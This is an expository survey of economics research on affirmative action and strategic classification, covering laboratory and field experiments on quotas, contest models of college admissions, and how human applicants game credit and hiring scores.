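In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) had people play the workers in Coate and Loury's model while a computer played the employers. Where the model predicted that a quota would end the stereotype, most features of that outcome appeared easily. Where it predicted a patronizing equilibrium, in which the employer keeps promoting people who fail the test, the players didn't behave as predicted. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, a working paper on the same experiments, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) say that people invested too much because of a certainty effect, meaning that people give extra weight to a sure outcome. In a patronizing equilibrium, workers who invest are sure of promotion, while the others only have a good chance of it.

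Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, used a similar design but added a case where the quota should reduce investment and a final stage without the quota. Their 90 players, students at Deakin University in Melbourne, all played disadvantaged workers, 30 in each of three cases. In every round, each player saw a random investment cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it. The better job was worth an extra 100 points. The instructions called this an "investment game" and didn't mention discrimination or quotas, so players noticed a quota only through the change in their chances of promotion.

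In the case where the quota should reduce investment, the model predicts that the employer will promote three quarters of the disadvantaged workers who fail. A worker who doesn't invest then gets the better job four times in five. Investing makes the better job certain, but that improvement is worth only 20 points, so only workers who can invest for less than 20 points should do so. Without the quota, investing is worth 40 points.

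The table shows how often players invested, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| What the quota should do | Before (10 rounds) | During (15 rounds) | After (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the stereotype | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| Raise investment only while it lasts | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| Reduce investment | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Players invested more than predicted in every case and at every stage. The certainty effect can't be the whole explanation, because in the first two cases the excess was largest before the quota, when someone who invested had only a one in ten chance of promotion. Feltovich and his co-authors suggest that people may have been reacting to change itself, or to being watched. Investment rose after five of the six rule changes, but these increases tended to fade.

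The effect of the quota itself is harder to determine. Average investment rose in the first case and fell in the other two, but players also invested less as the session went on, whatever the rules. After allowing for this decline, Feltovich and colleagues estimate that the quota raised investment in the first two cases and had no clear effect in the third. They had to extrapolate the decline, because every player went through the same three stages and nobody continued without a quota for comparison. In the first case, where the quota should have helped most, the share of players who invested was 43 per cent both in the last three rounds before the quota and in the last three rounds under it.

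The experiment therefore gives some support to the hopeful prediction and little to the pessimistic one, though without refuting it. In the third case, the estimate after the first few rounds was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the predicted fall of 20 percentage points. Removing the quota then raised investment in that case, as the model predicts.

### When people play the employers too

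Employers can be slow to change their minds, which a computer model reflects only if someone programs it to. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) had people play firms and workers. Each firm met a green or a purple worker and had to decide whether to hire without knowing whether the worker had invested. It earned 1,600 points for hiring a worker who had invested, 400 for hiring one who hadn't, and 1,200 for hiring nobody. Hiring therefore earned more on average than not hiring only if the chance that the worker had invested was above two thirds.

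At first, investing cost purple workers more. The experimenters then made the costs equal, but purple workers continued to invest less and firms continued to hire fewer of them. Workers and firms could see the past results for each color, and both expected them to continue. In the third stage, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers. The hiring gap practically disappeared, and purple workers invested more. When the subsidy ended, hiring and investment returned to roughly their earlier levels. The effect persisted somewhat longer if the subsidy had lasted twice as long as usual, but the groups remained unequal.

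Dianat and his co-authors also asked firms how likely a worker was to have invested, and the answers about purple workers hardly changed when the subsidy began or ended. A firm that thinks half of purple workers invest won't hire them without a subsidy, because it needs a two-thirds chance that a worker has invested. A subsidy of 400 points lowers that to one third, so the firm hires them. If it still thinks half of them invest when the subsidy ends, it stops hiring them. Coate and Loury's temporary remedies work only if employers revise their opinion of the group, and these firms didn't revise it enough.

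This experiment can't show whether guaranteed jobs discourage workers from investing, though. Its workers gain from investing only if a firm hires them, so their expected gain is highest when they are sure of the job. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, a worker who is sure of the job has no reason to invest.

There is also evidence from real workplaces that low expectations can confirm themselves. Dianat and colleagues cite a study by Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) of trainees in French supermarkets, in which minority workers performed worse under more biased managers. This fits the first half of the self-confirming process, in which treatment affects performance. But the study concerns managers' bias and effort at work, so it doesn't show whether a preferential hiring rule would have led anyone to acquire more skills beforehand.

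### Why a quota can make a contest worth entering

Coate and Loury's employer can offer any number of good jobs, but a college has a limited number of places, so a student's prospects depend on how well other students do. *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020) models this as a contest. Students differ in how hard they find it to learn, places differ in value, and the student who achieves most gets the best place.

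In a contest, extra effort helps a student only if it moves them ahead of someone else, so people work hardest when they have close rivals. A student who is far behind would have to work very hard to overtake anybody and may give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. A student who is far ahead can slow down without losing a place.

In a simple version, let the places be worth between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and let θ be what a unit of achievement costs a student, ranging from 1 for the ablest to 2. Beyond the minimum needed to take part, a student with cost θ will achieve

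∫ f(u)/u du, taken from θ to 2,

where f(u) is the density of competitors with cost u. Only weaker competitors count, because the student does just enough to stay ahead of them.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the disadvantaged group, the density rises linearly from 0 at a cost of 1 to 2 at a cost of 2, so most members have high costs. The advantaged group's density is the mirror image. A representative quota reserves the same mix of good and bad places for each group, so students compete only within their own group. The table shows what students achieve beyond the minimum.

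| Student's cost | One contest for everyone | Quota, disadvantaged group | Quota, advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The ablest disadvantaged students, fewer than 1 per cent of the group, work less because the quota removes most of their close rivals. Everyone else in the group works harder because more people are now within reach, and the group's average rises from 0.19 to 0.28. In the advantaged group, the ablest 17 per cent work harder and the rest work less, so the average falls from 0.42 to 0.35.

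Cotton and colleagues show that the pattern in the disadvantaged group holds generally, with a small share at the top reducing their investment and most of the others increasing it. The advantaged group's average investment could rise or fall. They contrast this with the traditional view that preferential treatment weakens incentives by lowering standards, but that view concerns a different situation. The workers in Coate and Loury's model are discouraged because the standard is too easy, whereas most of the students here are discouraged by rivals who are too good.

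### Paying pupils to compete in mathematics

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) tested the contest model in *Affirmative action and human capital investment* by paying pupils according to their rank in a mathematics exam. According to their 2014 working paper, 992 pupils from ten schools in Utah took part, in grades 5 to 8 (roughly 10 to 14 years old). The disadvantaged group was the lower of two neighboring grades, which had had a year less of mathematics. Everyone took a practice test, and the researchers then randomly assigned each pupil to one of two contests. In the first, seventh-graders competed with eighth-graders, and fifth-graders with sixth-graders. In the second, which represented affirmative action, pupils competed only within their own grade, for a proportional share of the prizes.

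The top 30 per cent in each contest won between $4 and $34. In the practice test, seventh-graders scored about half a standard deviation below eighth-graders. If those scores followed bell curves and nobody's rank changed, about 20 per cent of seventh-graders and 36 per cent of eighth-graders would win a prize in the mixed contest, compared with 30 per cent of each grade under the quota.

Pupils had ten days to prepare, and the researchers gave them a website with 125 practice problems and tracked how they used it. Earlier experiments measured only performance during a task. The following estimates are for the younger pupils and count those who never visited the site as zero.

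| | Mixed contest | Quota | Chance of a difference this large without a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the website | 7% | 16% | 1% |
| Minutes on the website | 3.0 | 8.6 | 5% |
| Questions attempted | 1.3 | 2.6 | 20% |
| Final exam score, out of 25 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3% |

The gain in the exam was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among pupils who took both tests, the gap between seventh- and eighth-graders shrank from 0.44 to 0.09 standard deviations under the quota, and from 0.50 to 0.37 in the mixed contest.

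The older pupils did not clearly lose motivation. Under the quota, slightly more of them used the website and their exam scores were 0.09 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance. A 2016 version of the paper reports a statistically significant improvement of 0.045 points between their two tests, but this must be a mistake, because the standard errors in the same table are far too large for that.

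The same version also reports results by pupils' ability. In the younger group, those in the middle half improved substantially, while a small number at the top did detectably worse. The older group showed the opposite pattern, with smaller effects. The contest model predicts these differences, and they are stronger evidence for it than the rise in the average, which could have other causes.

Ten days of practice probably explain only part of the rise in exam scores. Only 16 per cent of the younger pupils under the quota ever opened the website, and they practised for less than an hour on average. If the whole gain had come from them, each would have had to improve by almost four points, well over a standard deviation. Some pupils may have studied in other ways. Others may have concentrated harder in the exam, and Cotton and colleagues accept that this may account for some of the difference.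 This matters to a college or an employer because concentrating harder for 40 minutes doesn't make anyone better at mathematics.

About a tenth of the pupils missed the final exam. Among younger pupils, 17 per cent in the mixed contest were absent, compared with 11 per cent under the quota. The absentees from the mixed contest had done worse in the practice test, so their absence probably made the quota look less effective than it was.

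Using school grades in place of race separated the effect of competition from stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because a situation reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. Dianat and colleagues mention an experiment by Bracha, Cohen and Conell-Price suggesting that affirmative action for women could cause harm through stereotype threat. The Utah experiment couldn't detect such harm. The gap between the grades was also smaller than the gap of about 0.85 standard deviations between black and white eighth-graders in a national test. A quota should remove more discouragement when the gap is larger, but only if the model still holds over years of schooling, with a college place at stake instead of $34.

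### Changes in college admissions

Reforms of real admissions rules involve these larger stakes. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied the effects of a US Supreme Court ruling that reinstated affirmative action in three states. National data on the SAT, the admissions test, showed positive effects for both white students and underrepresented minorities. Administrative records from Texas showed that racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

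White students' SAT results improved too, which makes it less likely that the gap narrowed because they did worse. The attendance results suggest that the prospect of a college place changed what students did during the school year, since a student can't raise attendance just by trying harder on the day of a test.

In Texas, the minority students who improved were mostly in the top half of the test score distribution. Akhtari and colleagues explain that the policy most increased the return to studying for these students. A preference gives students no reason to work harder if a selective college is out of reach even with it. In the Utah contest, by contrast, the most able of the favoured pupils did worse. The two results are compatible because the top half includes many students whose admission is uncertain, and a few at the very top who would get in anyway could have relaxed without changing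 the overall pattern.

Ferman and Assunção (2011), cited by Cotton and colleagues, found that black high-school students' test scores fell after elite universities in Rio de Janeiro introduced a quota. Cotton and colleagues' explanation is that the quota covered only the top universities, so it mainly affected able students who were less disadvantaged to begin with. That is possible, but in Texas a preference that mattered mainly to stronger students seems to have had the opposite effect. The explanation would be more convincing if scores in Rio had fallen only among students who were almost certain of a place.

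Akhtari and colleagues also cite Estevan, Gall and Morin (2019), who studied an affirmative action programme at a large Brazilian university. The title, *Redistribution Without Distortion*, describes a third possibility, that a preference changes who gets in without distorting people's behaviour. This can happen if the rule's encouraging and relaxing effects are both small or cancel out.

The US Supreme Court ended most race-conscious admissions in 2023, but the effect on students can't be predicted by simply reversing the results from Texas. Feltovich and colleagues point out that removing a policy needn't undo the effects of introducing it, because beliefs about a group depend on past policies as well as current ones. They cite a study by Myers (2007), which suggests that minority employment in California fell sharply, relative to the rest of the country, after the state banned affirmative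 action in 1996. That study measured employment, so it doesn't show whether people had stopped acquiring skills.

### How far the results apply to scoring rules

None of these studies tested a lending or hiring algorithm. How far their results apply to one depends first on whether places are limited. A college that ranks applicants for 500 places is running a contest, whether a committee or a computer does the ranking. But if a lender has enough money to fund everyone above a certain credit score, applicants aren't competing, because one applicant's effort doesn't reduce another's chances.

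With a fixed threshold, a preference can still lead some people to try harder and others to ease off, but the first group need not be larger. Suppose applicants need a score of 10, the sum of their ability and effort, and nobody will put in more than 3 points of effort. People with an ability between 7 and 10 will make just enough effort to reach 10. If the lender lowers the threshold to 8 for one group, its members between 5 and 7 start making an effort, those between 7 and 8 make 2 points less, and those between 8 and 10 stop. If ability is spread evenly across this range, total effort stays the same. It rises if more of the group are near the bottom of the range and falls if more are near the top. The average gain in Utah therefore gives little reason to expect a similar gain from a lower credit-score threshold, although it is relevant to an algorithm that ranks candidates for a fixed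 number of jobs.

The laboratory experiments with computerised employers are the closest to a threshold rule that learns. In the experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, while the quota was in force, the computer reset its estimate for the favoured group after every round to the share who had just invested, capped at the other group's level. This is much like the short-sighted refitting in the model of Liu and colleagues. But the computer was given data on whether each worker had invested, including those it didn't promote, whereas a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

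An algorithm might also respond better to a temporary subsidy than the human employers did in the experiment by Dianat and colleagues. Those employers barely changed their beliefs when purple workers began to invest more. A model refitted to the latest hires would reflect the improvement and might keep accepting purple workers after the subsidy ended. This is a conjecture, and it would be wrong if the model gave a lot of weight to old data.

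Applicants would need to know that the rule had changed. Pupils in Utah received a sheet with their own practice score, the number of competitors, the spread of scores and the prizes. The players in Melbourne made 35 decisions that counted and saw ten results after each. A mortgage applicant has much less information and may not know that a preference exists, in which case even a strong incentive has little effect on investment.

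## Raising the score without becoming more qualified

An applicant who does find out how a lender's score works can respond in two ways. They can invest in becoming qualified, as people do in the models that give them that choice. Or they can game the score, which means spending money or effort to raise it without becoming more qualified. For example, a borrower with a poor record can pay to be added as an authorised user on a stranger's well-kept credit card account, a practice known as renting a tradeline. The stranger's history then counts towards the borrower's score, but the borrower is no more able to repay than before.

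### Where gaming ends and investment begins

A step is an investment if it improves the quality the decision-maker is trying to predict, and gaming if it raises only the score, whatever the person's motive. Suppose a student takes a bookkeeping course only because employers ask for the certificate. If the job involves keeping books, the course is an investment, because it makes the student better at the job. If the job is driving a van, and the employer treats certificates as a sign of diligence, the same course is gaming, because the student is no more diligent than before.

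*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) gives the example of people who take out extra credit cards because a bank's algorithm gives higher scores to those who have several. That is plainly gaming. Closing an unused card because an algorithm penalises open accounts is harder to classify. It changes neither income nor spending, but it might make a default slightly less likely, since the person can't run up a debt on that card after losing a job. Finding out whether it does would require data on repayment.

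Test preparation usually combines learning material that prepares a student for college, such as algebra, with learning tactics that only raise the score, such as when to guess. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, treat it as gaming, although they accept that SAT courses also teach some of the content.

### One published threshold, two costs of gaming

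The standard model of gaming comes from *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and two co-authors. The decision-maker announces a rule, and applicants then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The decision-maker wants to accept people according to the scores they would have without gaming. If everyone faces the same costs and these have a suitable form, a decision-maker who knows them can be almost as accurate as if nobody could game.

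Suppose acceptance is worth 1, raising a score by one unit costs 5, and people are qualified if their true score is at least 0.6. Nobody will spend more than 1, so people will raise their scores by at most 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 would let in everyone with a true score of at least 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 would let in exactly the people with a true score of at least 0.6, so the decision-maker would make no mistakes.

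Members of a second group, B, pay 10 per unit, so they can raise their scores by only 0.1. The decision-maker must use the same threshold for both groups.

| Threshold | Lowest true score accepted in A | Lowest true score accepted in B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Accepts unqualified members of A |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Accepts unqualified members of A and rejects qualified members of B |
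| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Rejects qualified members of B |

A threshold below 0.7 would also let in unqualified members of B, and one above 0.8 would also exclude qualified members of A, so the decision-maker stays between the two. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever gaming costs one group more, every reasonable threshold wrongly accepts only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects only members of the other. The same is true of rules that use several features if costs are linear, in which case applicants put all their effort into whichever feature adds most to their score per unit of cost.

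If the groups are equally large, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, all thresholds from 0.7 to 0.8 work equally well for the decision-maker. But if group B makes up only a fifth of applicants, the decision-maker would misjudge about 2 per cent of applicants with a threshold of 0.8 and about 8 per cent with a threshold of 0.7. The decision-maker therefore picks 0.8, and all the applicants it misjudges are in the smaller group. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would also prefer 0.8.

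Separate thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B would prevent the mistakes. Hu and colleagues exclude this option because decision-makers can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially if the law protects the group characteristic.

### The price of proving what is already true

Even a perfectly accurate threshold can require qualified people to spend a lot on raising their scores. With a threshold of 0.8, a member of group A with a true score of 0.65 must spend 0.75 to be accepted. If nobody could game their score, the threshold would be 0.6 and this person would be accepted without spending anything.

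Milli, Miller and two co-authors (2019) use "social burden" to mean the cost that qualified people must incur to meet the standard. Hu and colleagues report that this work shows that an institution must trade off accuracy against this burden, and that strict thresholds burden the disadvantaged group more. In the example, where true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost for a qualified person to reach the threshold is as follows.

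| Threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 quadruples the burden in both groups. The average for group B at 0.8 includes people who give up because acceptance isn't worth what it would take to reach the threshold.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold, which also burdens qualified people because more of them have to game to be accepted.

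Hu and colleagues prove that in some cases the decision-maker and both groups would be better off if gaming were impossible. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and gaming becomes impossible, the decision-maker can lower the threshold to 0.6 and make no mistakes. The same members of group A get in without having to raise their scores, and the qualified members of group B who were shut out get in too.

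### Why helping people to game can hurt them

If high costs hold group B back, a subsidy such as free test preparation can lower them. Unlike the investment subsidies discussed earlier, this subsidy for gaming doesn't make anyone more qualified. It also gives the decision-maker a reason to raise the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the decision-maker offers to pay half of group B's gaming costs. Both groups can now raise their scores by 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 classifies everyone correctly. Group B gains no places, because its qualified members were already getting in. Group B members with a true score of 0.65 used to spend 0.50 to reach 0.7, and now spend 0.75 to reach 0.8 even after the subsidy. Those with a true score of 0.75 used to spend nothing and now spend 0.25. In group A, unqualified people lose their places and many qualified people spend more. Only the decision-maker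 can gain, if avoiding mistakes is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, the subsidy also causes some qualified members of group B to be rejected. Gaming costs are 8√x + x in group A and 12√x in group B, where x is the score. People are qualified if their true score is at least 0.4 in group A or 0.3 in group B. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker's best threshold is 0.398, which accepts every qualified member of group B but also unqualified members of group A with true scores above 0.272. With a subsidy, the best policy is to pay 44 per cent of group B's costs and raise the threshold to 0.546. This wrongly rejects members of group B with true scores between 0.3 and 0.348. A member of group B with a true score of 0.35 is still accepted, but has to spend 0.99 instead of 0.47.

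The harm comes from the higher threshold. If the threshold had been 0.8 from the start and stayed there, paying half of group B's costs would have let in its members between 0.6 and 0.7 without hurting anyone in group A. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that a decision-maker who offers a subsidy should keep classifying people as before.

### When a better score brings some real improvement

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that people who reach a higher score succeed as often as people who had that score all along. This means they don't need to label each action as gaming or investment.

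For example, suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which passes 50 per cent at a score of 0.5 and 88 per cent at 0.7. Scores range evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone can raise theirs by up to 0.2. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. If raising a score were pure gaming, it would be 0.7. If people really improved, it would be about 0.67. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with only one score, the best threshold with improvement is never below the no-response threshold or above the pure-gaming one.

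They also show that treating every change as gaming is a better approximation than ignoring people's responses. In the example, when people really improve, the decision-maker misclassifies 10.2 per cent of applicants if it uses the best threshold, 10.5 per cent if it wrongly assumes that every change is gaming, and 18 per cent if it expects no response.

However, the assumption is generous, because it implies that a student who crammed to get from 0.5 to 0.7 will do as well at college as one who would have scored 0.7 anyway. Critics of test preparation dispute this. If cramming brings only part of the improvement in ability that the higher score implies, the best threshold in this example is between 0.67 and 0.7.

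### How a fairness constraint can encourage gaming

Zhang, Khalili and three co-authors found in 2022 that fairness constraints can encourage or discourage gaming. In their model, only unqualified people can game. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* lets everyone choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Improving is harder than gaming but usually raises the score further, and it always makes the person qualified.

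Whether someone games the score or improves depends on how far below the threshold they are. In the paper's simulation, acceptance is worth 1. Gaming reduces the person's payoff by 0.2 and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to the score, while improving reduces the payoff by 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for an unqualified person. Someone just below the threshold will very probably get in by gaming, which leaves them 0.1 better off than improving would. Someone 0.4 below has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting in by gaming, so improving gives them a higher expected payoff. With these figures, people switch from gaming to improving at about 0.115 below the threshold.

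Suppose the threshold for a disadvantaged group is 0.6. Its unqualified members improve if they score below 0.485 and game if they score between 0.485 and 0.6. If a fairness constraint lowers the threshold to 0.5, only those who score below 0.385 improve. People who score between 0.385 and 0.485, who would have become qualified, now game instead. In the advantaged group, where the constraint typically raises the threshold, more people improve. *Anticipating Gaming* derives this pattern for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, under conditions on where the thresholds lie.

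The paper then simulates the effect with credit-score data for black and white borrowers, assuming that both groups have the same costs and gain as much from each action. If the firm ignores people's responses, fewer black borrowers end up qualified under either constraint than under none, and the firm fails to satisfy the constraint once people have responded. If it anticipates the responses, more people in both groups end up qualified. Under demographic parity, a firm that anticipates responses lowers the threshold for black borrowers only slightly, because it expects more of them to improve, whereas a firm that ignores responses lowers it much further. Only the scores come from real borrowers, and the advantage of anticipating responses would be smaller if efforts to improve often failed to make people qualified.

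### Equal incentives for the right kind of effort

A regulator could constrain what the rule encourages people to do, rather than who is accepted. In the model of Efthymiou and colleagues, an outside body such as a regulator decides which features it wants people to improve. The decision-maker must then keep the difference between groups in their effort to improve those features below some limit.

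In a simple case of their model, the effort someone puts into a feature equals its weight in the score divided by that person's cost. Suppose job training has a weight of 0.6 and costs 1 in group A and 2 in group B, so the groups' efforts are 0.6 and 0.3. If the constraint limits the difference in effort to 0.1, the decision-maker must cut the weight to 0.2, and the efforts fall to 0.2 and 0.1. The rule then meets the constraint, but both groups train less and the score makes less use of a good predictor. If the groups' costs differed only for something the regulator didn't want to encourage, such as opening extra credit cards, the decision-maker could leave the weights alone.

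Efthymiou and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with American census data, which they split by age, country and education. Limiting the difference in incentives reduced accuracy most when the groups' disadvantages lay in the desirable features, which is also when the limit is most needed.

### Two people on either side of the line

Any sharp threshold also treats very similar people differently. With a threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example, a member of group A with a true score of 0.61 spends 0.95 and is accepted, while one with 0.59 spends nothing and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that no fixed threshold can satisfy a criterion that requires similar people to have similar chances. This holds however large a difference in chances the criterion permits per unit of distance between two people.

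A random threshold can give similar people similar chances. Suppose the decision-maker draws the threshold uniformly at random between 0.7 and 0.9 and announces it before people respond. The person with 0.61 gets in 55 per cent of the time and the person with 0.59 gets in 45 per cent. In general, spreading the possible thresholds over a wider range makes similar people's chances more similar.

Zuo and Khalili measured how much random thresholds reduce accuracy, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. On credit data, they reduced the largest difference in chances per unit of distance from 4.4 to 0.1, and the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On data from American law students, used to predict who would pass the bar exam, even a mild version lowered the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.59. Random thresholds also did little for fairness between groups. In the credit data, the acceptance rates of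 black and white applicants still differed by about 36 percentage points.

### Should applicants know the fairness rule?

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from fairness reversal, a result by Estornell and co-authors. A rule that satisfies a fairness constraint on people's original scores can become less fair than an unconstrained rule once people game their scores, even if both groups are equally good at gaming. In the following invented example, everyone can raise their score by 0.1.

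| True score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 15% |

On true scores, a threshold of 0.7 satisfies demographic parity because it accepts 20 per cent of each group. After gaming, it accepts everyone with a true score above 0.6, which is 50 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. A threshold of 0.6 violates parity on true scores, but after gaming it accepts 60 per cent of group A and 55 per cent of group B. The threshold that satisfies parity on true scores therefore produces twice as large a gap after gaming.

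Keeping the fairness constraint secret would make it harder to exploit. But Lv and colleagues argue that secrecy causes more qualified people to be rejected than disclosure does, because they don't know what they have to achieve, and that it makes people waste effort on the wrong changes. As a compromise, they propose that the decision-maker publish a list of constraints it might be using, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, without revealing which one applies. Applicants try repeatedly and learn from the decisions. In simulations with up to 40 rounds, this led to smaller gaps in acceptance rates than full disclosure did, and it accepted a larger number of qualified people than secrecy did.

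The protection may not last. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants eventually work out which constraint applies and then know as much as they would under full disclosure. In one set of simulations, the gap in acceptance rates grew from 0.181 after five rounds to 0.193 after 40. Most people apply for a mortgage far fewer times than that, so real applicants might remain uncertain for longer, but they would also learn less about how to qualify.

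In the invented example, a simpler remedy is to set the threshold at 0.8, which would accept 20 per cent of each group after gaming. The reversal happens only because the decision-maker checks the constraint on scores from before people respond to the rule. A decision-maker who can predict the response can publish the rule and still satisfy the constraint. How well this works in practice depends largely on whether decision-makers can predict how real people will respond.

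### A field experiment with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the study. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, then taken $30,000 in a day.

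Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use and offered them a new "challenge" every week. In control weeks, they didn't have to do anything. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behavior, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviors and amounts at random, which let them measure how strongly people responded.

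The third kind of challenge resembled a credit score. The app promised participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for instance, a high income or high intelligence. Some participants received only this message. Others also saw the exact formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what they would earn. The researchers also randomly varied whether the formula was standard or accounted for gaming.

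In an online appendix from August 2026, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the estimated cost of changing each behavior. In their model, the change in someone's behavior equals the reward per action divided by this cost. The estimates imply that a reward of 1 cent per action would lead a typical person to

- send about 29 more texts a week,
- make about two more calls, or
- receive about one more call.

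More complicated patterns, such as variation in the length of calls, were harder to change than simple counts. People who considered themselves good with technology found it easier to game the score.

These differences between people cause most of the trouble. Suppose a formula uses one behavior. Let x be how much of it someone normally does, c their cost of changing it, y the correct payment, and β the reward per action. The robust method chooses β and a constant α to minimise the average of

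(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

A standard method leaves out β/c, the extra amount people do because of the reward. If c is the same for everyone, so is β/c, and the constant can cancel it, much as a threshold of 0.8 cancelled gaming when there was only group A. But someone who finds texting twice as easy as the typical person would send 57 extra texts for a 1-cent reward instead of 29, and this difference doesn't help predict income. The robust method therefore tends to give less weight to behaviors that people can easily change.

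The robust formulas were more accurate than the standard ones on average. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of the standard ones by 23 per cent (standard error about 6 points) and that of the robust ones by 9.3 per cent (standard error about 4 points). Allowing for gaming therefore reduced the loss from revealing the formula by about three fifths, though this figure is quite uncertain.

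Gaming seems to have done more damage than the model predicted. For income, the appendix predicts that disclosure would raise the standard formula's typical error by 9 per cent, from $3.57 to $3.88, and the robust formula's by well under 1 per cent. The measured losses are much larger for both formulas, though they combine several targets and so aren't strictly comparable.

Many systems rely instead on keeping the formula secret and refitting it often. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where refitting fails. The formula alternated between relying heavily on an easily gamed behavior and almost ignoring it. After 1,000 refits, its average squared error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, compared with about 7 for the robust method. The simulated people responded exactly as the robust method assumed, which real people won't do.

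The experiment is a fairly pure test of gaming, since sending more texts for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. It is less informative about loans, where the stakes can be higher and applicants may have months to learn. Measuring how hard it is to game a formula also took many weeks of random rewards. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper survey that asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. They predict that an income formula based on the answers would have a typical error of $3.64 after disclosure, close to the $3.59 for the one based on the experiment.

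## Decisions in stages and people who plan ahead

The participants in Nairobi dealt with one formula for one week, and their involvement ended when they were paid. A college's decision has longer-lasting effects because employers use it in their own decisions. Applicants who expect to apply again can prepare for later rounds, and a lender can consider how today's rule will change next year's applicants.

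### An employer that draws conclusions from admission

Kannan, Roth and Ziani, in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, model college admissions followed by hiring. Each student has a type, a number that measures their value to the employer. Types follow a different bell curve in each group. The entrance exam shows a student's type plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the college admits everyone above a threshold. Grades also show the type plus noise, and the college can make them more precise, for example by setting more assignments. The employer knows the admission rule and sees each graduate's group and grade. It hires a graduate if their expected type is at least the cost of hiring.

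Leaving admission aside, suppose that types average 0 in group B and 1 in group A, and that the types within each group and the noise in grades both have a variance of 1. A student's expected type is then halfway between their grade and their group's average. For a grade of 1.5, this is 0.75 in group B and 1.25 in group A, so an employer with a hiring cost of 1 hires only the student from group A.

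This problem remains even if the college ignores group membership. If it requires an exam score of 1 from everyone, admission raises the employer's estimate of both groups. But the exam is noisy, so group membership still helps predict a graduate's type. The employer now requires a grade of 1.16 from group B and 0.16 from group A.

The college might have two goals. The first is equal opportunity, which here means that a student's chance of getting through college and into the job depends on their type but not on their group. The second is irrelevance of group membership, which means that the employer treats graduates with the same grade alike. The table applies three policies to the example, with a hiring cost of 1. The last column covers students whose type is exactly 1.

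| Policy | Exam score required (B, A) | Grade required by the employer (B, A) | Chance of getting the job (B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same exam threshold, with grades | 1, 1 | 1.16, 0.16 | 22%, 40% |
| Separate exam thresholds, with grades | 2.36, 1 | 0.16, 0.16 | 7%, 40% |
| Same exam threshold, no grades | 1.22, 1.22 | none | 41%, 41% |

The separate thresholds make the employer ignore group membership, but only because the college demands far more from group B. Affirmative action usually does the opposite. If the college lowered group B's exam threshold from 1 to 0, the employer would raise the grade it required from the group from 1.16 to 1.65. More of the group's type 1 students would get into college, but their chance of getting the job would stay at about 22 per cent.

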